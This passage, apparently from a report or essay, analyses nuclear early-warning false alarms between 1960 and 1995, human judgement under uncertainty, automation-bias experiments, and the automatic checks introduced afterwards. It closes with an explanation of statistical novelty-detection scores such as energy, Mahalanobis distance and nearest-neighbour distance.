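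A clue depends on the signal if an officer finds it by comparing the warning with what a real attack should produce. The best-supported clues of 1960, 1979 and 1995 were of this kind. Petrov's clues in 1983 mostly were not, although people cite his case most often as proof of human judgement. Even his count of five missiles depended only partly on the signal, because the computer supplied the number but he interpreted it using his beliefs about American plans.

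This matters because a clue in the signal that the alarm is false would normally be absent in a real attack. An officer who doubts the alarm because there are no impact points or radar detections of warheads has to change his mind if they appear. But a belief that nobody would attack today is just as strong on the morning of a surprise attack.

None of these clues revealed the cause, and in the first minutes probably nobody on duty knew it.

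### Mount Hebo and the Kuril Islands

In two lesser American alarms, clues from the signal also told people that something was wrong. In one, in October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo reported a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) off Oregon, but no other radar confirmed it. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the cause was still unknown. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. They had considered a Soviet object falling out of orbit, but further work made that look "less probable", and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Odom expected that the cause might never be known.

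A year later, Hart and Goldwater named a falling rocket body as the cause and expressed no such doubt. Investigators may have learned more by then, or the senators may have been given a more certain account than the evidence supported.

The duty officer was right to hold off either way, but doing so went against the procedure. In his memo on the day of the alarm, Odom wrote that the officer should "technically" have called a higher conference that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. If the missile had been real, the delay would have used up some of the few minutes they had. Odom added that a few weeks earlier another radar had also reported a track with "high confidence", which was also an object falling from orbit. He called that report accurate. "High confidence" evidently meant that the radar was tracking the object well, but a frightened listener could easily think it meant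 the object was a missile.

The Kuril alarm is closer to the Norwegian one, because the missiles were real. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the United States detected Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches from there were not unusual. But Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the "fan" of one track, the area where the missile might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. and closed it five minutes later, when they had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

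Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater mention four. Odom thought officers might have managed without the conference but that calling it was prudent. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 without waiting for the conference. A better estimate of where the object would land settled the matter, as it did in 1995, and getting a better estimate mostly takes time.

### Four out of four

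Four correct judgements in four alarms is a perfect score, but it is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose that each time a false warning arrives, people have the same chance p of accepting it as real. The chance of n correct judgements in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4, this gives a bound of about 53 per cent. Crews who accepted slightly more than half of all false warnings would still reject all four one time in twenty. Adding Mount Hebo and the Kuril launches lowers the bound only to 39 per cent.

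The routine American record looks much more impressive. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. None led to a missile attack conference. If all 147 count as successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2 per cent. Officers were holding these conferences at a rate of 98 a year, so a 2 per cent failure rate would still mean about two failures a year.

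Officers also held 3,703 routine conferences in the same eighteen months. Including them would push the bound below a tenth of one per cent. This is a flaw in the method, because routine events reveal very little about how people handle something strange.

The trials were not independent, although the calculation assumes they were. The same crews used the same procedures and sensors, and what they learned from one odd detection helped them with the next. Suppose the 147 detections were of only ten kinds (an invented figure), and that a crew either understands a kind or does not. There would then be only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26 per cent. Counting by kind is more relevant to an unfamiliar sensor condition, since by definition nobody has practised on it.

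The four famous alarms happened over 35 years under two rival commands, with different equipment and rules, so there is no single failure rate to estimate from them.

These incidents are also not a fair sample of false alarms. Writers remember them because they were frightening, which makes them harder cases than the average false alarm. But the sample also leaves out any false alarm that started a nuclear war, since few historians might have survived to record it. Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* says its examples are only a fraction of the false alarms reported on the American side, and that many others on both sides are probably unreported or still classified.

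Even the American count of conferences omits what would be the most useful evidence, the cases where people dismissed false data without calling a conference. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody kept records of false data caused by computers or communications equipment, although NORAD's spokesmen thought it happened two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980, for example, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and screens at the reserve command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, as Podvig recounts on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). Dismissing the numbers was correct, but the count would also have omitted a careless dismissal.

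The most serious limitation is that no real attack has ever occurred. People can fail by accepting a false warning or by dismissing a true one, but only the first kind of failure was possible in these cases. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the screen would also have been right 147 times out of 147. Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem. They wrote that the controllers had been quite good at recognising erroneous data, but asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar stray data.

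### Being right without noticing anything

An officer can get every false alarm right without ignoring the screen, just by starting with a strong belief that an attack is unlikely. Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier for Petrov's five missiles, shows how.

An officer at NORAD in 1979 might have put the chance of a Soviet attack at 1 per cent a year. With about 98 conferences a year on possible threats, roughly one in 10,000 would then concern a real attack. If the officer saw a display that looked exactly like an attack, he would have to consider how often false alarms produce such a display. If a real attack always would and one false alarm in 100 would too, the display would be 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. Seeing it would raise the odds of a real attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the officer would correctly conclude that the alarm was almost certainly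 false.

He has noticed nothing wrong, because nothing was wrong in this example. The same reasoning would have given the correct answer in 1960, 1983 and 1995, but it would also have led him to dismiss the same display in a real surprise attack, at least until more evidence came in.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet officers thought this way. Podvig writes that they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or conventional fighting, which allowed them to dismiss false alarms and malfunctions. He thinks this expectation and the operators' low opinion of their own equipment both helped keep the Soviet Union safe.

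Such a belief protects people less in a crisis, when they need it most. If a crisis raises the officer's starting odds of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same display raises them to even. A clue from the signal loses much less of its value. Suppose that every satellite and radar would stay silent in only one in a thousand real mass attacks, but almost always in a false alarm caused by bad data. Silence would then divide the odds of an attack by about 1,000, bringing them down from even to about 1 in 1,000 in the crisis. The American officers of November 1979 had this kind of evidence. Petrov had much less of it, so his success is weaker evidence of what would have happened if tensions had been higher.

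Prior belief doesn't fully explain the record, because officers did notice that sensors were reporting nothing in 1979 and that impact points were missing in 1960. But they would probably have reached the same verdict without noticing these signs, so we can't judge from the verdicts alone how good they were at noticing them.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that operators who have lost confidence in a system are also less likely to believe its warnings, whether real or false. He thinks this made the decline of the Russian system in the 1990s safer than it looked, and that the more reliable American system may carry the greater overall risk of a mistaken launch. To illustrate with invented numbers, a poor system that raises ten serious false alarms in a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that leaders act on it, would produce an average of 0.01 mistaken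 launches a decade. A good system that raises only one, with a 1 in 50 chance that leaders act on it, would produce 0.02.

That argument makes sense for a country that can wait for explosions before it responds. But a country that plans to fire before the warheads land needs warnings it can believe, so it can't treat distrust as a safeguard in the same way.

### When people got it wrong

The perfect score also depends on which events one counts. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, all but one recognised the order as a mistake, and the exception, a division-level centre, put its unit on alert. An alert order is not a missile warning, but this is a rare case with both a recorded failure and a known number of chances to fail. One failure in thirty is a rate of about 3 per cent,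 with an upper bound of about 15 per cent. The centres may have telephoned each other, in which case they made fewer than thirty separate judgements.

People have also misread unfamiliar conditions as hostile. When infrared sensors on satellites were new, operators mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for an enemy laser jamming one of the sensors, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group.

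Air defence, where crews also have only minutes to identify something on a screen, has a worse record. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft confused it with a Korean airliner that crossed its path. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which a spy plane was unlikely to show, but Chatham House notes that this alarmed no one on the ground. The mood was the same later that month, when Petrov doubted his computer.

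In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes this as a case in which humans had the final decision and trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. It reports that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Wrongly doubting a computer can be just as deadly as wrongly trusting it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected that answer and shot the plane down. A habit of doubting the computer would have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

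### Luck, organisations and "human safeguards"

After the alarms of June 1980, Brown told President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alarm. But he was confident that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", as the National Security Archive quotes him. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked because, although the electronics had produced false information, "the human part correctly evaluated it".

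This is a fair description of what happened, but the record falls far short of supporting it as a forecast, since even the most generous reading of the conference count is consistent with a failure rate of 2 per cent.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan treats the false alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen now and then in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly. No one can foresee every combination of faults in such a system. According to the Archive's summary, Sagan saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, while officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or somebody with the wrong tape. Officials then treat a good outcome as proof that the system is foolproof, and learn little from it. Sagan also thinks that during serious political tension, the same alarms could have led jumpier officers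 to launch bombers or do worse.

The record partly bears him out. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so someone had learned from the earlier alarm. But Podvig's reconstruction of the night of 3 June, on his website, shows how an organisation can keep escalating after its members have recognised an error. NORAD assessed the data as false at about 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later, the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and two minutes after that an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Escalating was an odd way to do that, and Podvig calls the explanation much too generous.

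He suspects that people were following the checklist instead of using their judgement, and suggests it might have helped if the checklist had included the option "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". The Mount Hebo incident and Petrov's alarm both ended well partly because an officer put his own judgement ahead of the procedure. The two officers deserve credit for that, which makes it harder to present the outcome as the work of the system.

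In *On the Brink*, a review of a book about nuclear accidents, Sagan writes that accidents will happen and that American policy too often appears to assume they won't. He concludes that no sensible goal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch.

Bruce Blair puts more of the blame on the plans for using the weapons. In the late 1970s, American war planners adopted the option of launching under attack, which means firing while enemy missiles are still on their way. Blair thinks this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that a nuclear attack was in progress or had already happened. Under this option, even good officers have only minutes to judge correctly whether an attack is real, using sensor data alone.

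Blair, who had met Petrov, also thought it mattered a great deal who was on duty. Chatham House quotes his opinion that Petrov had not been "trained and conditioned" to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final. Petrov was only there because a colleague was ill, which suggests that the world was lucky. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, whom Chatham House also cites, complains that people keep leaving luck out of the lessons they draw from such events.

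Podvig gives luck a smaller role, because the command posts above Petrov would also have had to mistake the alarm for a real attack. In a 2022 post on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he was certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. By 2025, he called this only likely, which seems wiser, because additional command posts help only to the extent that they judge independently. Until the radars could report, these posts had only the same satellite data and the opinion passed up from Petrov's post.

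Luck may also have helped when people failed to react to something real. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet forces raised their readiness, but the American warning network "sounded no alarm bells", according to Chatham House. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer in Europe, did notice and advised against responding in kind. Many people credit him with preventing an escalation. But a later official review found that he had acted on instinct, and he said he was unsure what he would have advised had he known the full extent of the Soviet alert. He made a good decision on incomplete information, and the incident shows that a crisis can end well even when the warning system misses what it was built to detect.

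### Experiments on over-reliance

Researchers can test how people respond to advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, but nobody can run such a test with a real nuclear attack. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. On those cases, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

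Bad advice from a person can mislead people too. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers significantly less accurate under either label. This is relevant to the warning chain, where people at each command post hear the opinion of those at the post below.

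The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Checking was easy in 1979, when officers could compare the false display with direct sensor data, and probably harder in 1983.

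Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. When experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or did not appear. But the radiologists showed the bias while doing their own job, so expertise does not reliably protect against it.

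The closest recent test with future officers is a study by Kahn and colleagues, who in May 2025 gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target to identify. Each cadet then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the algorithm's mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

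This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference. Cadets are not assigned to West Point at random, so the academy may have admitted people who already had better judgement rather than taught it to them. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, and nothing serious depended on their answers.

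They also cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that is less encouraging for missile warning. People make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov doubted his satellites, which often failed. A crew whose system has been right for years has had much less practice at doubting it, which is close to Podvig's worry about the American system.

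The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites some experiments in which people under time pressure relied more on the automated system and others in which they relied on it less. It is therefore hard to predict whether a crew with five minutes left would rely on the system more or less.

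## Automatic checks installed after false alarms

Crews have less to judge if machines stop a false warning before it reaches a screen. After most of the known false alarms, engineers tried to do this with two kinds of check. A known-cause filter blocks one identified source of false data, such as the moon. A consistency check compares things that should agree in a real attack, such as the number of missiles on a display and the number the radars are tracking, so it can expose a fault that nobody foresaw.

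### Moon, vehicles and satellites

The first filter at BMEWS kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. McManus's memoir *BMEWS* calls it the Moon Gater. Technicians switched it on when a forecast showed the moon about to rise in front of a radar, and the receivers then changed frequency every one and a half seconds. Scripps News likewise reports that the radar changed frequency faster than a pulse could travel to the moon and back.

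This works because the moon's echo takes much longer to return. An echo from a missile within range returns in about 0.03 seconds or less, almost always before the next change of frequency. The moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the receiver is tuned to another frequency. The transmitter must have changed frequency too, or the receiver would have missed the missiles as well. At most about 2 per cent of missile echoes would arrive just after a change and be missed. If McManus has the interval right, the radar needed at least three frequencies, because about three quarters of the moon's echoes would arrive after two changes, when a receiver with only two frequencies would be back on the original one.

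The filter left the receivers slightly out of tune, and lights in the monitoring room routinely turned yellow, the colour for a marginal component.

Electrical interference at the site caused the next false reports. Ray traces the interference to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to signal generators used to maintain the receivers. The station fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and allowed the generators only inside closed, screened rooms. Soon afterwards, satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms at both Thule and the Alaskan station. In July 1961, nine months after the moon alarm, engineers installed a modification at both sites that excluded satellites.

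The Air Force had asked for protection against meteors and atmospheric effects, but the alarms had other causes, and each remedy came only after the alarm it addressed. But NORAD's staff did not overreact to the moon or to the interference. The interference appeared in only one of the radar's two fans, and the computer needed crossings of both to project a path. That requirement worked as a crude consistency check and helped with two causes that the designers had apparently not considered.

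It could not exclude satellites, which cross both fans. A precise enough track would show that a satellite in a stable orbit will not hit the ground, but an object about to fall out of orbit is coming down. That may be why an old rocket body still produced a false missile report at Mount Hebo in 1979.

### Three alarms from one fault

The American alarms of May and June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to test the communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s and affected different posts at different times.

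The chip was in a multiplexer, a device that prepared the computer's output for the lines. The sensors and NORAD's main computer were working correctly. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The fault first occurred on 28 May, when false counts appeared for a few seconds at two command posts. NORAD began investigating but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

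On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The count reached 200, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum that Brown sent to Carter that week. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

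Six minutes after the first false display, the command's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false:

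- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The display did not follow any logical sequence that a missile launch would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

All three are consistency checks, and none required anyone to know about the chip. The first was very quick because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false counts. The third would have been useless in November 1979, when every post received the same simulated attack. The 220 missiles reported to have landed should have been another reason to doubt the warning, since there had been no explosions.

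The Strategic Air Command started its engines despite these doubts because its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack.

### A trap that missed its target

After 3 June, NORAD added a program to catch a repeat of the error. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, calls it a "software trap". NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

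The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve command post's showed 2,020. Brown told Carter that the new program "did not immediately identify the error". About two minutes after the first false display, the Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines.

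This was close to an ideal test for a known-cause filter, because the same fault had returned in the same configuration. A White House note from that day describes the false information as almost identical to that of 3 June. But this was only one trial, and the programmers had at most three days and did not yet know where the fault was.

They may have put the trap in the wrong place. *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1981) includes a Pentagon statement that the faulty chip was on the board connecting a minicomputer to the communication line. A program that checked the message before it reached that board would have found the correct zeros. But none of these documents records where the trap checked the message, and "not immediately" could mean the trap found the error late.

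People handled the second false alarm, on 6 June, better. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false count, although false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. (GAO lists this alarm among the threat assessment conferences, but according to the White House note it stayed below that level.) NORAD's staff were already looking for the fault, and the main command posts had kept a telephone line open since 3 June, according to the National Security Archive. Even so, the Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display.

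### Replacing more than the chip

NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the suspect equipment, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used for assessing an attack in detail.

Investigators were fairly sure of the cause but could not prove it. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again. The usual explanation, that zeros became 2s, is slightly incomplete because it cannot account for the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the 6 displayed on 6 June.

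One possible answer is that the chip, a 74175, holds four binary digits, or bits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns 0 into 2. Turning 0 into 6 (0110) or 9 (1001) takes two wrong bits. A chip that usually got one bit wrong might occasionally have got two wrong.

The Pentagon decided not to rely only on replacing the chip, which would have been enough if the diagnosis was right and nothing similar ever failed. It announced better error detection so that a similar failure would not go unnoticed, in a statement that Richard DeLauer, the official in charge of research, quoted to the House committee.

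The simplest repair was to give the line-test message its own format, which reported only the state of the line and had no space for a number of missiles. A damaged test message could no longer look like an attack, whichever component failed.

NORAD also added programs that traced each message through its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a computing company, helped design and verify another test, the cyclic redundancy check. It works much like dividing a number by 7 and sending the remainder along with it. If a count of 0 is changed to 200 on the way, it still arrives with remainder 0, but dividing 200 by 7 leaves 4, so the receiver detects the error. The real check uses binary arithmetic and a much longer divisor.

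NORAD used the cyclic redundancy check together with a simpler test called a parity check, which adds a bit to make the number of 1s even. If each digit has its own parity bit, the parity check catches a 0 that has become a 2, because one bit has changed. It misses a 0 that has become a 6 or a 9, because two changes leave the number of 1s even. A cyclic redundancy check of ordinary length catches all three errors.

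These tests show only that a message arrived as the sender composed it. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have passed, because NORAD's computers had processed it as genuine data and would have given it a valid remainder. The sender also has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part, or the damaged version will pass the test.

Other changes helped people check the data. A new display at NORAD showed what the command was sending to the other posts, and monitors on the lines sounded an alarm whenever an attack message went out.

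The Strategic Air Command changed its rule as well. On 13 June, Brown still told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the bombers had to go on higher alert at any indication of missiles, however unlikely. But by late July, Budura listed a new rule, under which the command would wait for direct sensor data or for NORAD to express confidence in the warning. Hart and Goldwater describe it as an interim change that applied "under most conditions". The new rule would probably have kept the bombers' engines off on both 3 and 6 June, because the satellites and radars were detecting nothing.

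The main system returned to normal operation in November 1980. DeLauer testified the following May that it had since worked without a flaw, but six months is too short to judge protection against rare faults. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures. That suggests the reforms limited the consequences of errors better than they prevented them, though it does not show which reforms were responsible.

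### Keeping test data out

To prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm, NORAD built a test facility in Colorado Springs with no electrical connection to the live system. It cost $16 million and began operating in September 1980. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again, because nobody would be testing software on the live computers any more.

That is true of tests on NORAD's own computers. But a separate computer in Colorado would not have prevented the two test-data errors of March 1980, because one started at a west-coast radar and the other in the satellite system's ground stations.

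The crew of the radar, a Pave Paws station, had run two simulations successfully before starting a third. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the computer then "mis-correlated" one simulated target as a real one. Correlation here means matching new detections to an object the computer is already following. Somewhere in that process, the computer evidently stopped treating the simulated missile as test data. The contractor promised to correct the software.

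The failure was less serious than it sounds, because such tests are meant to find errors before a station enters service, and a NORAD general was monitoring this one. NORAD could also have stopped the report with a simple rule to ignore anything sent by a station not yet in service. Instead, the system depended on the computer keeping real and simulated targets apart. Labels and switches can keep out data known to be false only while they are set correctly, and the next day's error came from a switch in the wrong position. William Perry, then in charge of Pentagon research, immediately sent a senior official to NORAD to recommend further corrections.

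### A second view of the missile fields

After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union seems to have adopted both kinds of check. Forden and colleagues write that engineers changed the system's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections of sunlight. This is a known-cause filter, though a fairly broad one, because by 2000 the satellites' operators had collected more than 15 years of data on natural effects.

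In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently also began to maintain a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. It let the system observe the American missile fields from two very different angles, and Forden and colleagues expect at least one view would always be free of reflections.

The geometry supports them. If the new satellite was above the equator at about 25 degrees west, then from Malmstrom it would be almost due east, at or just below the horizon, and about 70 degrees from the direction in which clouds were scattering sunlight forwards during the 1983 alarm. Towards sunset, the geostationary satellite would be the one facing the glare. It would also see Malmstrom edge-on, so it would detect a missile launched there only after the missile had climbed roughly 40 kilometres.

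A second satellite reduces false alarms only if the system uses it to confirm the first. Suppose each satellite independently raises a false alarm with probability f and misses a real launch with probability m. Then:

- If both must report a launch, the chance of a false alarm is f² and the chance of missing a launch is 2m − m².
- If either one is enough, the chance of a false alarm is 2f − f² and the chance of missing a launch is m².

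If the false alarm rate f and the miss rate m are both 1 per cent, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 1 in 10,000 but nearly doubles missed launches. Accepting either report does the opposite. Forden and colleagues call the new satellite a backup, so it is unclear which rule the Soviet Union used. They infer the connection with 1983 partly from the timing, but satellites take a long time to plan and build, so this one may already have been in development before Petrov's alarm.

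For the alarm of 1995, the only reported remedy was outside the Russian system. Norway changed its procedures for announcing launches, as Podvig notes.

### Which kind of check the record favours

Filters built to catch a known cause of false alarms often worked against that cause. Ray writes that the moon filter effectively eliminated false alarms caused by the moon, which must have risen in front of the Thule radars thousands of times afterwards. Nobody counts the alarms that a filter prevents, so the historical record understates the value of these filters. But no such filter could have stopped the first alarm from a new cause, and the one built in a hurry in June 1980 failed to stop even a repeat.

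Consistency checks exposed unfamiliar faults before anyone had identified the cause. The moon echoes gave no impact points, and in 1979 and 1980 the sensors had detected no attack to match the false data. In 1979 and 1980, though, people made the comparison. Brown told Carter that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated", and the repairs of 1980 mostly gave the people making these checks better information. The incidents therefore support comparing independent data, but they include hardly any trials of a machine doing so alone.

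Consistency checks also have limits. They could have done little in 1995, because the rocket was real. GAO still expected false launch reports from radars because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

A real attack could also fail a consistency check. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early on. A machine that blocked every warning that the sensors did not all confirm might then suppress a true one, because the radars that should have confirmed it had been destroyed.

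## How an automatic novelty check works

Each consistency check of 1980 depended on somebody thinking of the comparison. A novelty check works from a description of the familiar data instead, in five steps:

1. Choose the features, the numbers that describe each input. The coin sorter's features were diameter and weight.
2. Fit a description of the familiar data. This can be a set of averages and spreads, or simply a stored copy of every example.
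3. Score each new input by how badly it fits.
4. Compare the score with a threshold.
5. Raise a flag if the score is beyond the threshold.

The choice of features matters most, because the check can't detect a difference that the features don't record. Designers can use direct measurements or take features from a trained classifier. A neural network that classifies images produces a list of numbers at each layer and uses the final list to choose a category. Designers usually take that final list as their features. Training shaped its numbers to separate the network's own categories, so they may leave out whatever makes an unfamiliar input different.

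### Four ways to score an input

A classifier first gives each category k a raw score z_k. It then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest of these as a novelty score:

highest class probability = max_k p_k

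If a classifier's highest probability is low, no category stands out, so the input may belong to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this number is misleading on its own, because a classifier can give a high probability even when its answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar.

Part of the trouble is that the conversion discards the overall size of the raw scores. Suppose a classifier sorts signals into "missile" and "background". Raw scores of 10 and 5 give a missile probability of 99.3 per cent, and so do raw scores of 5 and 0. The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the difference:

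E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raw scores of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 0, but the first pair has an energy of about −10 and the second about −5. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energies, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains, so the signal with scores of 5 and 0 looks less familiar.

The other two scores use the features instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input lies from the average of the nearest category, allowing for normal variation. This is the Mahalanobis distance:

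D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is its average over the familiar examples of category c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With a single feature and category, D is the number of standard deviations between f(x) and the average.

Mahalanobis distance works best if each category forms a neat oval cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided that assumption by storing the familiar examples themselves. They scale every feature list to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input z to its k-th closest familiar example:

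r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

If k is 10 rather than 1, a single odd recording among the familiar data has less influence. The check is fast enough, since searching billions of stored images can take milliseconds.

Much of the later work refines these scores. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that Mahalanobis distance often fails on inputs similar to the familiar data, and proposed a relative version. This version subtracts how far the input is from the average of all the familiar data, which removes some of the variation that the categories share.

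### Two sensors that should agree

Mahalanobis distance can reveal an unusual combination of sensor readings even when each reading is within its own limit. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a count of suspicious detections. Engineers standardise each count by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is typical and 1.5 is moderately high. In the familiar data, the counts have a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together.

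With one category and two features, a and b, whose correlation is ρ, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both counts are moderately high, at (1.5, 1.5), then D² = (4.5 − 4.275) / 0.0975, or about 2.3. If the satellite's count is high and the radar's is low, at (1.5, −1.5), then D² = (4.5 + 4.275) / 0.0975 = 90.

When the familiar data follow a bell curve, a two-feature D² exceeds a value t with probability exp(−t/2). The threshold that 99 per cent of familiar readings stay below is therefore −2 ln 0.01, or about 9.2. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for a classical radar detector. The reading (1.5, 1.5) is well below the threshold, while (1.5, −1.5) is far above it.

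Neither number is unusual alone. On a bell curve, about 13 per cent of readings are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so a separate limit on each sensor would have to be very strict to catch the bad reading. Ordinary distance from the centre is 2.1 for both readings, so it can't distinguish them either. The bad reading is unusual because of the gap between the sensors. With a correlation of 0.95, that gap has a standard deviation of only 0.32, and a gap of 3 is about 9.5 times that, or about 90 when squared.

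In effect, the check derives from the data the rule that the sensors should agree, which the crews of 1979 already knew. It also flags agreement at an unusual level. A reading of (10, 10), with both sensors reporting far more than they ever have, gives a D² of about 103. A real mass attack might produce such a reading, and the check would score it as even more unusual than the disagreement.

### What the threshold promises

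Real data rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so engineers usually set the threshold from held-out data, which are familiar examples that they did not use to fit the description. They score these examples and set the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the chosen false-flag rate. For a rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 examples, the threshold is the 9,900th score in ascending order.

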